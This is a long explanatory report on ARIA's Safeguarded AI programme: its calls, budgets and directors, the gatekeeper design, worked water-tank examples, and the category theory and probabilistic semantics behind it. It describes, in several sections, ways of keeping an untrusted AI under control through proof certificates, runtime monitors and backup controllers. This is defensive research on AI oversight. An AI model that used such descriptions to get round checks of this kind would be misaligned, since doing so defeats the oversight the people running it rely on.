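# The expertise that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme recruited

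## The programme and the work it needed done

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme that tries to provide mathematical guarantees for AI systems and the software that AI writes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, has run it since mid-2024 and expects to end it in late 2027. Parliament created ARIA by statute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds it, and it is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, as Lewin (2025) reported in *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*. Following that model, ARIA gives much of the control to a Programme Director, usually appointed for three years. The director picks a neglected area, writes a thesis on what might be possible there, chooses the researchers to fund and redirects them as results come in. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds Creators.

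David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", was the first director of Safeguarded AI. The thesis that set out the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), begins by criticising how developers check AI systems today. In an evaluation, testers put a finite list of prompts to a model and count the unsafe answers. An unsafe answer proves there is a problem, but if testers find none, they still know little about prompts outside the list or the elaborate ways users chain model calls together. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, takes many hours of human work and is limited to what those people think to try. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that would hold across an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

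Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and lets it operate only within agreed limits. The gatekeeper belongs to a wider family of methods that Dalrymple, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and others described in a position paper. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* credits that paper with the term "Guaranteed Safe AI". A guaranteed-safe system needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world outside it; a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which supplies an auditable proof certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Because the proof is relative to the world model, it remains valid even if the model leaves out something that happens, and the system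 may still do harm.

Dalrymple accepted evidence of varying strength from the verifier. He preferred a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification, with a certificate proving the bound. He also accepted statistical estimates with a known bound on their error after a practical amount of computation. The weakest evidence he accepted was an estimate that becomes correct only in the limit, provided an adversarial search had first looked for the worst case among the possibilities the model leaves open.

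### The gatekeeper on a water pump

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. A town's water tank must always hold between 1 and 5 metres of water. When the pump runs, it adds 3 centimetres to the level each minute. The town draws off between 1 and 2 centimetres a minute. An AI will decide each minute whether to run the pump.

Engineers first build the world model, and an AI assistant drafts much of it. The model contains the water level, the pump's rate and the range of demand. Nobody has reliable odds for how much water the town will draw in a given minute, so the model gives only the range, with no probabilities inside it. Economists and philosophers call this Knightian uncertainty. The engineers do have odds for the pump's switch, which fails to respond to a command with a probability of at most one in a million in any minute. People then audit the model line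 by line, because every later step depends on it being true.

The next step is the specification, which might require that the probability of the level leaving the permitted band during a day be no more than 0.2 per cent. That limit can be expressed mathematically, but its value is for the water company, its customers and its regulator to choose.

An AI now trains a controller, probably a neural network, and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The proof relies on the network always signalling the pump to turn off when the level is above 4.98 metres and to turn on when it is below 1.02 metres. With the pump on, the level rises by at most 2 centimetres a minute, so from 4.98 metres or lower it can't pass 5 metres within the minute. Above 4.98 metres, the pump is off and the level falls. The same reasoning applies at the lower limit, so a level that starts inside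 the band stays there as long as the switch works. The chance that the switch fails at least once in the 1,440 minutes of a day is at most 1,440 in a million, or 0.144 per cent.

The AI submits the controller along with this argument, written in a formal language, as a proof certificate. A small checking program, ideally one that has itself been proved correct, goes through the steps, compares 0.144 with 0.2 and accepts the certificate. If the town had asked for 0.1 per cent, the checker would have rejected it, and the AI would have had to find a better controller or a sharper argument. A sharper argument does exist, because one ignored command does no damage when the tank is half full. The check doesn't depend on the AI being trustworthy, and it takes little effort even though finding the proof may take an enormous amount. Dalrymple therefore thought it reasonable to give the search to a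 powerful AI that nobody understands.

Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the world model. If the level drops by 4 centimetres in a minute, a main has probably burst. The model did not allow for a burst, so the guarantee no longer holds. Dalrymple's design also included a backup controller, less efficient but safe in a wider range of situations, to take over when the verifier can no longer guarantee that the main one is safe.

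A pump like this does not need frontier AI. Dalrymple had in mind electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks, and he set four conditions for choosing among them: scientists should already understand the system in principle, it should not be chaotic, the difficulty should come from the number of parts, and there should be an existing method to beat. In systems that large, even proving the two facts about the network for every input it could receive becomes a research problem.

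### Who each step calls for

Dalrymple split the work into technical areas and aimed each of the three main ones at a particular kind of sceptic. Technical Area 1, then called Scaffolding, was to answer people who think nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Technical Area 2, machine learning, was for those who accept that such a specification is possible but doubt that an AI trained to satisfy it could compete economically. Technical Area 3, applications, was for those who expect the economy to adopt ordinary AI anyway.

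The theory area, Technical Area 1.1, was responsible for the language of the pump's world model. School algebra would be enough for one pump, but Dalrymple wanted a single framework that could host differential equations, random processes, networks of events and much else, so that models from different fields could be combined. For example, a lockdown in a model of an epidemic should change the demand in a model of the power grid. This work needed category theorists, who study how systems compose, and semanticists of probabilistic programs, who work out exactly what a program means when it mixes outcomes whose odds are known with outcomes whose odds are not. He planned to give them one or two projects each, let them change course every quarter or even every month, and judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.

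Technical Area 1.2, the backend, covered storing the models, tracking changes to them and running the checker. It called for software organisations with strong mathematics and expertise in databases, version control and type checking (the automatic detection of ill-formed expressions). Technical Area 1.3 called for designers and specialists in human-computer interaction, because the engineers who audit the pump model need to be able to understand it on screen. The 0.2 per cent went to Technical Area 1.4, sociotechnical integration. Its teams were to come from the social sciences and work out how people with different interests can agree on an acceptable risk.

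The machine-learning area was responsible for training the controller, finding the proof and developing the AI assistant that helps to draft the model. Dalrymple wanted one UK-based institution to do all of this, with excellent machine-learning researchers, first-rate cybersecurity and a board that would decide what to release. He expected the work to make AI both safer and easier to misuse, so its results would stay secret by default, whereas Technical Area 1 would publish its code and papers openly. He left open whether the programme could attract strong enough people for this area, from within the country or from abroad. The applications area needed people with practical knowledge of equipment such as pumps. These would be firms or would-be founders with access to a real industry, and they could keep the rights to what they built.

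### The calls and their numbering

ARIA recruited for these areas in stages. The table's plans for the first three calls come from Dalrymple's thesis, which described the teams he wanted but gave no sums. The machine-learning plan comes from the archive of past calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. The tooling plan comes from the February 2025 notice *ARIA* by Innovate UK Business Connect, a network that advertises public funding for innovation. The network's May 2026 notice, also titled *ARIA*, gives the size of the cybersecurity awards, and the essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written from inside ARIA, gives their total.

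| Call | Opened | Planned budget | Planned awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | April 2024 | – | Researchers with one or two projects each |
| Applications | August 2024 | – | Many small first-phase projects, then 2–4 full teams |
| Sociotechnical integration | 2024–25 | – | 2–4 teams |
| Tooling (backend and interfaces) | February 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 teams |
| Machine learning | April 2025 | £18m | One non-profit, after a first phase with up to 5 teams |
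| Cybersecurity | May 2026 | £20m | Blue teams at £2.5m–£3.5m each; a red team at £2m–£3m |

The machine-learning award would have been by far the largest, giving one institution close to a third of the programme's funding. In its first phase, competing teams had three and a half months to write full proposals. The tooling call was a little broader than Dalrymple had first planned. In his thesis, he expected only one or two organisations to work on the backend and one or two on the interfaces.

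In the cybersecurity call, blue teams build security-critical software and prove that it has the properties it should, and the red team attacks the result. At the advertised prices, £20m would pay for the red team and roughly five to seven blue teams. ARIA reopened the call to blue teams on a rolling basis on 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off on 31 October. It expected to fund only a small number of projects that way.

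Documents from before May 2026 use "TA2" for the machine-learning area, which ARIA cancelled in November 2025. Later documents use it for applications, which Ammann moved from third place to second in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. A 2025 document about TA2 therefore concerns an £18m machine-learning laboratory, while one from late 2026 concerns teams who prove software secure. Technical Area 1 kept its number and became Tooling. Its backend became "infrastructure" and its human-computer interface became "interaction paradigms". Sociotechnical integration had already moved once, because the first draft of the thesis, in February 2024, placed it under machine learning.

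The programme's aim had changed along with the numbers. Ammann gave two reasons. Frontier AI had advanced faster than predicted in the original thesis, so ARIA had decided, while Dalrymple was still director, to put the £18m into tooling instead of specially trained models. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had also become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. Most of the pump example still applies. Ammann's version of the programme still has a world model, a specification, a certificate and a checker, and still depends on people who can build them. It no longer includes the plan for a dedicated institution to train the AI that does the drafting, proving and controlling.

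### Who has run it

Dalrymple joined ARIA in October 2023 with its first cohort of directors. He had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as an engineer at Twitter. Bengio later joined as Scientific Director. ARIA said he was a good fit because of his research agenda, "Cautious Scientist AI", a search for efficient ways to give high assurance that an AI system won't take harmful actions.

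Nora Ammann had worked with Dalrymple since before the launch, first as Technical Specialist. Her background is in complex systems, philosophy of science and political theory, and she had co-founded PIBBSS, a research initiative that brings other disciplines to questions of AI risk. By the end of April 2026 she had succeeded him as Programme Director (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026), and he had become Technical Advisor. ARIA presented the handover as a normal result of fixed terms.

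Ammann is probably still the Programme Director, although ARIA's team list doesn't confirm it. In late 2026 the list on the *Safeguarded AI* programme page included Agustín Martínez Suñé as Science and Technology Lead, Dalrymple as Technical Advisor, and two staff who handle delivery and support, but no Programme Director. ARIA introduces the list as the core team that supports its Programme Directors, so it may leave directors out. The same page still carries the notice of Ammann's appointment, with no mention of a successor. She also described herself as running the programme in her profile at MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers, though that dates from May 2026.

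## Category theory: describing systems by their parts and connections

The pump needed only school algebra, but a power grid needs several kinds of mathematics. Engineers describe its voltages with differential equations, which give the rate at which a quantity changes. They describe breakdowns with Markov processes, in which the odds of the next random step depend only on the present state. Petri nets suit repair crews and spare parts. In these diagrams, an event takes tokens from some places and puts tokens in others. The controller is a program. Specialists in each of these have their own notation and software, so a proof about the controller usually doesn't cover the parts of the grid that are modelled in other ways.

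In its theory call of April 2024, ARIA sought a language that could host all four and more than a dozen other kinds of model. The language had to support three ways of combining them: a system could switch between modes, as a grid does when a line fails; two systems could run side by side and agree at a shared boundary; or the output of one system could set the input of another. ARIA also wanted an engineer to be able to change one component and update the whole model and its proofs without starting again. It saw part of the problem as modellers being divided into clusters, each unfamiliar with the others' abstractions.

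The programme has made what Ammann calls a "bet" on category theory, because graphs, Petri nets, circuits and the syntax trees of programs are all collections of objects related under specific rules. She rejects the alternative of picking the most general existing language and asking everyone to use it, because building in any single language would limit the applications too early. She and the call both compare the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), John Baez, a mathematical physicist outside the programme, suggested that software based on general abstract mathematics is also more flexible and easier to verify.

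### Boxes, wires and functors

A category consists of objects and arrows between them, also called morphisms. An arrow from A to B followed by an arrow from B to C must give an arrow from A to C. Every object has an arrow that does nothing, and bracketing a chain of arrows differently doesn't change the result. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the objects are legal positions and the arrows are possible moves. In modelling, the objects help keep track of what each number means. Baez told Wolchover that if someone types "35" into conventional software, the program doesn't record whether it means 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses of a drug.

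Two water tanks are enough to show the rest. Each has a cross-section of one square metre, so its level in metres equals its volume in cubic metres. Water enters tank 1 at a rate u and leaves each tank at a rate proportional to the level:

```
tank 1:  dh1/dt = u - k1·h1      outflow k1·h1
tank 2:  dh2/dt = q - k2·h2      outflow k2·h2

 u --> [ tank 1 ] --- k1·h1 ---> [ tank 2 ] --> k2·h2
```

Each box's interface is its inflow and outflow, and its level is internal. The wire between the boxes sets tank 2's inflow q equal to tank 1's outflow k1·h1. Joining the boxes therefore means substituting k1·h1 for q, which turns the second equation into dh2/dt = k1·h1 - k2·h2. The combined system is also a box, with inflow u and outflow k2·h2, so an engineer can attach a third tank in the same way.

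A drawing like this is called a *string diagram* when it follows exact rules. Boxes represent processes, wires represent what passes between them, and moving a box on the page does not change the diagram's meaning if the connections stay the same. Other Creators use these diagrams to describe random processes.

A *functor* translates one category into another and preserves the way arrows join. One functor translates tank diagrams into differential equations. An engineer gets the same equations whether she translates each box and then combines the results by substitution, or joins the boxes and then translates the whole diagram. She can therefore check the translation one box at a time.

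*Functorial semantics* uses functors to give a formal language its meaning. The idea goes back to William Lawvere's work of 1963. In *Cartesian Double Theories* (2023), Lambert and Patterson describe a theory as a category and a model of the theory as a functor out of it. For the tanks, a second functor could take the same diagram to a Markov process in which single litres move at random times. One language can therefore have many kinds of model, because the diagrams stay fixed while the functor determines the kind of mathematics.

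### Joining in one direction, abstracting in the other

Suppose an engineer cares only about the total volume, T = h1 + h2. Adding the two equations cancels the flow between the tanks and leaves dT/dt = u - k2·h2. This still depends on h2, which T alone doesn't determine. But h2 is between 0 and T, so the total changes at a rate between u - k2·T and u.

Suppose u is 0.1 cubic metres a minute and both constants are 0.05 per minute, so that each tank settles at 2 metres. If T is below 2, the lower bound is positive and the volume must rise. The simpler model is therefore enough to prove that a total starting above 2 cubic metres never falls below 2. But it can't rule out an overflow, because it allows the total to rise by 0.1 cubic metres every minute for ever, as if all the water stayed in tank 1.

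In its theory call, ARIA asked for several such relationships between models. Ignoring tank 2 gives an exact simulation of tank 1, because tank 1's equation doesn't depend on tank 2. Tracking only the total volume gives a sound abstraction, which includes everything the real tanks can do and some things they can't. ARIA also asked for approximations with a bound on the error.

A *double category* has two kinds of arrow, one drawn horizontally and the other vertically, and squares that show when arrows of the two kinds are compatible. The programme uses one kind of arrow for joining systems and the other for abstracting them. Corfield (2025) gives an example in *Category-theoretic systems theory* where the objects are sets, one kind of arrow is a function and the other is a relation. A square exists when the functions send any two elements related by the first relation to elements related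 by the second.

The tanks fit this pattern. One relation pairs the levels and the inflow with the rates of change that the two equations allow. Another pairs the total and the inflow with any rate between u - k2·T and u. The functions add up the levels and the rates. The square is the fact just proved, that rates allowed by the full model always add up to a rate allowed by the simpler one.

Squares are useful because they join along their edges. If someone connects a third tank downstream, the engineer can feed the range of the pair's outflow, 0 to k2·T, into the third tank's equation without going back to h1 and h2. Anything she proves about the resulting model also holds for the three real tanks.

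Earlier categorical theories of systems could do only part of this. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) reviews two established approaches. One uses operads, which describe patterns for wiring many systems together, and the other treats each system as an arrow from its inputs to its outputs. Both leave out maps between systems, such as abstractions, trajectories and the stability certificates discussed below. Baez and colleagues added maps, but only between systems with identical interfaces. Courser's thesis removed that restriction, but its approach hides the wiring pattern and divides every interface into inputs and outputs.

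In their double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), Libkind and Myers keep the wiring pattern as an object in its own right and also allow maps that change the interface. DOTS covers both systems joined by feeding outputs into inputs, like the tanks, and systems joined by sharing variables. Sharing variables is the better description if an open pipe connects the tanks at their bases, because water can then flow either way and neither tank is the input. Users of the theory must define for themselves what counts as a system, an interface, a connection and a map, and must show that these compose as the theory requires.

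### The six projects

ARIA's list of theory Creators includes six projects that rest mainly on this mathematics.

| Lead | Host | Project | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Doubly Categorical Systems Logic | Active |
| David Corfield | Independent | Philosophical Applied Category Theory | Active |
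| Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Profunctors: A unified semantics for safeguarded AI | Active |
| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets | Active |
| Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | True Categorical Programming for Composable Systems | Closed |

Myers has the central role. His team included Sophie Libkind, Owen Lynch and David Spivak, according to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), and their main publication is the DOTS paper. Topos Research UK, based in Oxford, is building ideas from the theory into CatColab, a modelling platform meant for scientists in general, according to the note *ACT for modeling*.

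Capucci works on specifications and wants a theory of the languages for writing them that has the same two directions as the theory of systems. In his slides *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025), he presents the framework as a distillation of older work on automata, string diagrams and transition systems.

Corfield, a philosopher, planned to use category theory to overcome the limits of philosophers' traditional formal tools. He also planned to study type theory, causality and graded modal logic for the other teams. His teaching material includes slides explaining double categories, in which he says that *Seven Sketches*, the standard introduction to applied category theory, needs updating because it came out before double categories spread through the field.

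Gambino's project is about profunctors, which generalise relations by giving the set of ways in which two things are connected, not just whether they are. His project's title proposes profunctors as a single semantics for the programme. Hadzihasanovic began with Petri nets, while Master and Mihejevs began with a programming language built on categories.

Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had cut all but a few theory teams off from the main project in late 2025 and let them do whatever they wanted. The main project then had three parts: a "categorical core" of software, which Baez thought Hadzihasanovic, Lynch and two others would build; DOTS; and example applications, including one by Master on Petri nets whose tokens carry data. Baez warned that he hadn't spoken to enough of the people involved and might have details wrong.

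Myers was originally supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez called a huge job. The new plan was for Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others to write a 300-page "thesis" on the whole system by September 2026. The theory was still growing a month before that deadline, when seminar slides from the Topos Institute (2026) sketched how to build a systems theory from regular logic, a fragment of ordinary logic with "and" and "there exists" but no negation.

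### How Capucci and Myers compose stability proofs

Engineers can often prove that each part of a system is safe, but each proof relies on assumptions about what the other parts do. The clearest result so far is in Capucci and Myers (2026), *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, which works out when such proofs combine into a proof about the whole system.

They start from a simple machine with a state, an input and an output. Its certificate has three parts: a set of safe states, an assumption about the input and a guarantee about the output. It is valid if two things hold:

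- from a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state;
- in a safe state, the output meets the guarantee.

The wiring needs a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumption about the whole system's input, must imply the assumption that each part makes. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee for the whole. If the wiring and every part pass, the whole system passes without anyone re-examining the inside of the parts. This rule covers joining parts into a whole, and another covers abstraction. If there is an exact map from a detailed system to a simpler one, a certificate for the simpler system gives one for the detailed system.

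Both rules come from the fact that a certificate has nearly the same form as the machine it certifies. A certified machine is therefore itself a machine, in a category where every set comes with a predicate marking some elements as safe, so the existing algebra for joining machines also applies to certificates. Capucci and Myers prove a general theorem along these lines. To get the two rules for a new kind of system, one must specify its predicates and how a predicate on states extends to changes of state. If these fit together as the theorem requires, both rules follow.

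For differential equations they replace yes-or-no predicates with *Lyapunov functions*. A Lyapunov function is a quantity like energy that is zero only at the system's resting point and falls whenever nothing disturbs the system. The number itself isn't essential, as *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) points out. What matters is the nested regions it marks out around the resting point, which the system can't leave once inside. With an outside disturbance a, the function φ must satisfy

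```
α(a)  ≥  dφ/dt + κ(φ)
```

where κ(φ) is the rate at which φ would decay if left alone and α(a) is the most that the disturbance can add.

Each tank satisfies this with its own level as φ. For tank 1, u = dh1/dt + 0.05·h1, and tank 2's equation has the same form with q in place of u. The sum of the levels does not work as φ for the pair, because tank 2 receives the 0.05·h1 that tank 1 loses, which leaves no decay term for the water in tank 1. That sum is T, the abstraction that could not rule out an overflow.

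Counting tank 1 double solves the problem. Let V = 2·h1 + h2. Then

```
dV/dt  =  2u - 0.05·h1 - 0.05·h2  ≤  2u - 0.025·V
```

With u at 0.1, V falls whenever it is above 8. If V starts at 8 or less, it never exceeds 8, so the level in tank 1 never exceeds 4 metres and the level in tank 2 never exceeds 8 metres. These bounds are loose, since both tanks settle at 2 metres, but they are finite and follow from separate facts about the two tanks and the wire.

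Capucci and Myers call the decay that a connection uses up its *slack*. In V, the wire uses half of tank 1's decay, and in T it uses all of it. Slacks add up as engineers connect more systems, and the stability proof survives only while enough decay remains. If someone pumps tank 2's whole outflow back into tank 1 while fresh water keeps arriving, no choice of weights works, and rightly so, because those tanks really do overflow. (Their Lyapunov functions must be smooth on both sides of the resting point, which the plain levels are not. The squares of the levels, with tank 1 again counted double, meet this condition.)

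Control theorists already knew that stable systems stay stable when connected in series. Capucci and Myers use this case, taken from Eduardo Sontag's work, as their example, although the printed version appears to swap two subscripts in the condition on the slack. Their contribution is the common algebra, which also covers automata and decision processes under uncertainty. The Lyapunov case doesn't follow from their general theorem. They had to build it separately in an appendix, partly because the general construction doesn't allow slack. They leave practical implementation to later work, along with properties more complicated than staying safe, such as reaching a goal repeatedly.

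### What contributors need to know

In ordinary software verification, someone tries to prove that a program meets its specification. Both are written in existing languages, whose designers have usually settled what each statement means. The theory Creators have to design such a language, for systems that include water and electricity as well as code. They prove facts about every model that anyone might later write in it. A mistake in the rule for joining systems could affect every proof that uses the rule, not just the proof about one program.

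A contributor therefore needs graduate-level category theory, including monoidal categories (which put systems side by side), fibrations (which attach predicates to systems and carry them along maps) and double categories. She also needs to know at least one modelling tradition well enough to tell whether an abstract definition captures it. Capucci and Myers, for example, had to know what control theorists mean by stability and why it matters to them. Few people learn both, and the call didn't require any one applicant to know everything on its list. Each applicant had to state a problem precisely enough that someone could in principle encode it in a proof assistant, and to name success criteria, such as proving three properties of a construction. The call excluded most software development at this stage.

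ARIA expected the mathematics to be hard for outsiders. Its call invited people who make videos and interactive tutorials to apply, so that more engineers could learn to use the results. Specialists also find parts of it difficult. In *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories* (September 2025), Corfield asked other category theorists to help him understand the central definition in Libkind and Myers's paper, more than six months after presenting his own slides on the subject.

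### Does the abstraction outrun its uses?

Category theory had this reputation long before ARIA existed. Some mathematicians question whether it tells them anything new, and even its admirers call it "abstract nonsense", according to Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. Capucci described applied category theorists to Wolchover as underdogs and said it is "a bit true" that nobody likes them.

Sceptics can draw two good examples from Wolchover's reporting. Baez called for "green" mathematics in 2011 and saw climate models as a natural target, yet he and others told her that category theory has no foothold in climate science. Existing climate models are patched together without much rigour, but they work. Hadzihasanovic said that when mathematicians propose to rebuild a model from first principles, the modellers ask how long it will take, and the mathematicians have to admit that "it's a big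 investment before you can reap the benefits".

Her other example is StockFlow, software that Baez built with several others, including Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who models disease outbreaks. It lets specialists model different aspects of an outbreak separately and then combine the models. The mathematician Tom Leinster said people could genuinely use it, and Osgood teaches it to his students, but epidemiologists have not widely adopted it.

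CatColab originally treated each model as a small category of its own. In *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, Patterson (2026), of the Topos Institute, concedes that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, "cannot be usefully seen as categories in the small", and proposes to let those models be plain sets. This shows category theorists applying more structure than a problem needed and then having to remove it, though it doesn't undermine the use of categories to connect models, which is DOTS's purpose.

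Defenders reply that the theory saves work later. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) gives an example from its own software. Diagrams of gene regulation and diagrams of cause and effect in the economy look different on screen, but the same code handles both because they are mathematically identical. So far, this has saved work for the people writing the tool but not for the scientists using it. In his reply to Baez, Capucci makes the more modest claim that much of the programme's work combines existing methods, and that the new part is doing all of it at once.

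Capucci's defence is better because the programme needs guarantees, and a patched-together proof gives none unless someone has shown that the patches preserve the guarantee. Climate scientists can do without this, since a patched-together model can still give useful forecasts. The tank example doesn't show that the theory is needed, because any control engineer could find the right weights without double categories. The theory would be worth the effort on a system with hundreds of parts of different kinds, where no one person can hold the whole proof in mind, but nobody has yet published such a case. AI might also reduce the effort that Hadzihasanovic described. Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the programme's languages, and they could do much of the rebuilding that human modellers won't.

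Baez stayed out for nearly the opposite reason, because he worries that mathematics this flexible will be useful for the wrong things. He points out that his own work for epidemiology helped inspire DOTS. Capucci accepts that nobody working at this level of abstraction can rule out harmful uses. He thinks mathematicians should encourage good applications and be politically active, and he expects the work to do more good than harm.

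## Probabilistic programming and models of uncertainty

The water pump's world model gave a probability that the switch would fail, but only a range for the town's demand. A language for world models needs an exact rule for what such a combination means, and probabilistic programming researchers have worked on such rules for decades.

A *probabilistic program* is ordinary code with two extra commands. One makes a random choice with stated odds, such as tossing a biased coin. The other states an observation and discards every run that is inconsistent with it. People mostly write these programs for inference, which means working out how likely each output is given what they have observed (Gürtler and Kaminski, *noDice*, 2026).

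Gürtler and Kaminski, who work outside the programme, give the example of a plane coming in to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts on the left. In each of three steps it may move one place to the right, first onto the runway and then off it. A sensor reports the true position 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three positions at random. Its three reports are left, runway and right, in that order. If the vehicle moves on with probability 0.75 at every step, the chance that it is still on the runway is about 1.2 per cent. Because the driver's speed is unknown, Gürtler and Kaminski let the driver choose, at each step, between a 0.5 and a 0.75 chance of moving on, without assigning probabilities to that choice. Their tool, noDice, computes that the chance of the vehicle still being on the runway is then about 3.6 per cent in the worst case.

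### Running programs and proving what they mean

The *semantics* of a program is the mathematical object it stands for. The runway program stands for a single probability distribution over positions if the driver's speed is fixed, and for a set of such distributions if the speed is left open.

Writing and running probabilistic programs is a different skill from proving facts about the language they are written in, and someone can be very good at one and unable to do the other. A statistician picks a model, feeds it data in a language such as Stan or Pyro, and judges whether to trust the result. A semanticist proves facts about every program in the language, for example that swapping two unrelated lines never changes the answer.

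Among researchers in probabilistic programming, ARIA mainly wanted those who work on semantics. Its theory call asked for formal semantics and prioritised short descriptions over fast computation. When an applicant asked what "formal criteria" meant, ARIA replied that they were hoped-for theorems that would be the main result of a paper. It pointed to two examples, both about probabilistic programs. One concerns certificates for whether such programs finish, and the other concerns a verified compiler that turns them into probability densities.

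Gürtler and Kaminski report that modern probabilistic languages usually have no command for an open choice like the driver's. Hiring people who were fluent in those languages would therefore not have been enough.

### Chance, open choice and missing results

The call named three kinds of uncertainty that a world model should be able to combine. *Stochasticity* is chance with known odds, like the pump's switch. *Nondeterminism* means that several things could happen and the model includes no odds, as with the town's demand. The odds may be missing because the modeller doesn't know them, because an opponent will decide later, or because the modeller left out detail on purpose.

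*Partiality* means a program may give no result. This can happen because the program runs forever, but ARIA told applicants that contradictions count too. If the runway sensor reported a sequence that no run of the model could produce, the program would have no runs left to infer from.

Partiality combines easily with either chance or open choice. Combining it with chance gives a *subprobability*, in which the probabilities add up to less than one. Suppose a simulation returns "flood" with probability 0.1 and "no flood" with probability 0.7. The missing 0.2 is the chance that it returns nothing, so a cautious engineer would put the risk of a flood at up to 0.3. Combining partiality with open choice only requires allowing the list of options to be empty.

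### A coin toss between identical choices

Chance and open choice are much harder to combine. Suppose someone may pick a or b, an open choice written {a, b}, and a fair coin is tossed before she picks. She gets the same offer whether it lands heads or tails, so the whole arrangement should equal {a, b}. But if she waits for the toss, she can pick a after heads and b after tails, so that each comes up half the time. That even mixture was not among the original options, which were "certainly a" and "certainly b".

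This puzzle rests on two laws that seem reasonable. A coin toss between identical things should change nothing, and a choice made after a toss should amount to a plan for both results. Varacca and Winskel show in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism* that anyone who accepts both laws must also accept a third, that whoever can choose a or b can choose a random mixture of them. Plain lists of options break this third law. Mathematicians have a standard recipe for combining two kinds of effect, called a *distributive law*, but Varacca and Winskel prove that none exists for the usual models of chance and open choice. In *Reasoning about Probability and Nondeterminism*, a group of experts call the laws "tricky to get right" and admit to past mistakes of their own.

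The usual repair is to include the mixtures. A set of distributions is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. {a, b} then covers everything from "certainly a" to "certainly b", including the even mixture, so the extra coin adds nothing. A convex set of probability distributions is also called a *credal set*, and the call described credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining chance with nondeterminism. *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2020) gives a machine-checked version of the repair. Convex sets of subprobabilities, a construction in *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020), also cover partiality.

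Varacca and Winskel instead gave up the law that tossing a coin between identical options changes nothing. Their model records every toss, even when both results are the same, so some familiar laws of probability no longer hold. It suits a chooser who can't toss coins of her own, while convex sets suit one who can.

### Two pumps and a 1 per cent limit

With credal sets, the result of a safety check depends on what the engineers know about how failures are connected. For example, a town might have two water pumps, each with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 of failing on a given day. The town runs out of water if both fail, and it will accept at most a 1 per cent risk of that.

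If the pumps fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so the chance that both fail is between 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

If the engineers assume nothing about the dependence between failures, the probability that both pumps fail on the same day is between 0 and 0.05. It is 0 if the pumps never fail on the same day, and 0.05 if every failure comes from a power cut that stops both. It can't be higher than 0.05, because the first pump fails on every day that both fail.

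The call defined correctness as a bound on harm that holds for every model in the class, so only the top of each range matters. If the pumps fail independently, that figure is 0.0025, a quarter of the limit, but without independence it is 0.05, five times the limit, and the design fails. The result therefore depends on a claim about power supplies, manufacturers and repair crews, which someone has to check. The engineers may not need full independence. If they can show that the second pump fails on at most a fifth of the days when the first does, the risk is at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which just meets the limit.

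Convex sets can't always express independence exactly. Suppose two pumps fail independently, each with probability 0.01 in one description and 0.05 in another. A convex set that contains both descriptions must also contain their average, in which each pump fails with probability 0.03 and both fail with probability 0.0013. If the pumps were independent in that average, both would fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The verdict still holds, because an average of probabilities is never higher than the highest of them.

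### An opponent who can see the coin

Alexandra Silva's project dealt with choices left open for an opponent to make. In a distributed system, the opponent may be the scheduler, which decides the order in which processes run. The designers of a cryptographic protocol don't know the probabilities of the scheduler's decisions, so the protocol must protect the secret whatever the scheduler decides.

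*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen, Silva et al., 2024) begins with two programs in which an opponent tries to match a fair coin. The programs consist of the same two lines in opposite order. If the opponent guesses before the toss, she is right with probability 1/2 whatever she does, but if she guesses afterwards, she can be right with any probability from 0 to 1.

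Zilberstein and colleagues' logic is "demonic", meaning that a claim about the results must hold for every way the opponent could choose. Proofs work through the program one line at a time. If the first line always leads from situation A to situation B, and the second from B to C, then the two together lead from A to C. This step requires a rule for combining the meanings of the two lines into the meaning of the pair, which plain sets of distributions lack. Zilberstein and colleagues obtain such a rule by using convex sets, which include all mixtures of the distributions they contain. The added mixtures represent an opponent who chooses by tossing biased coins.

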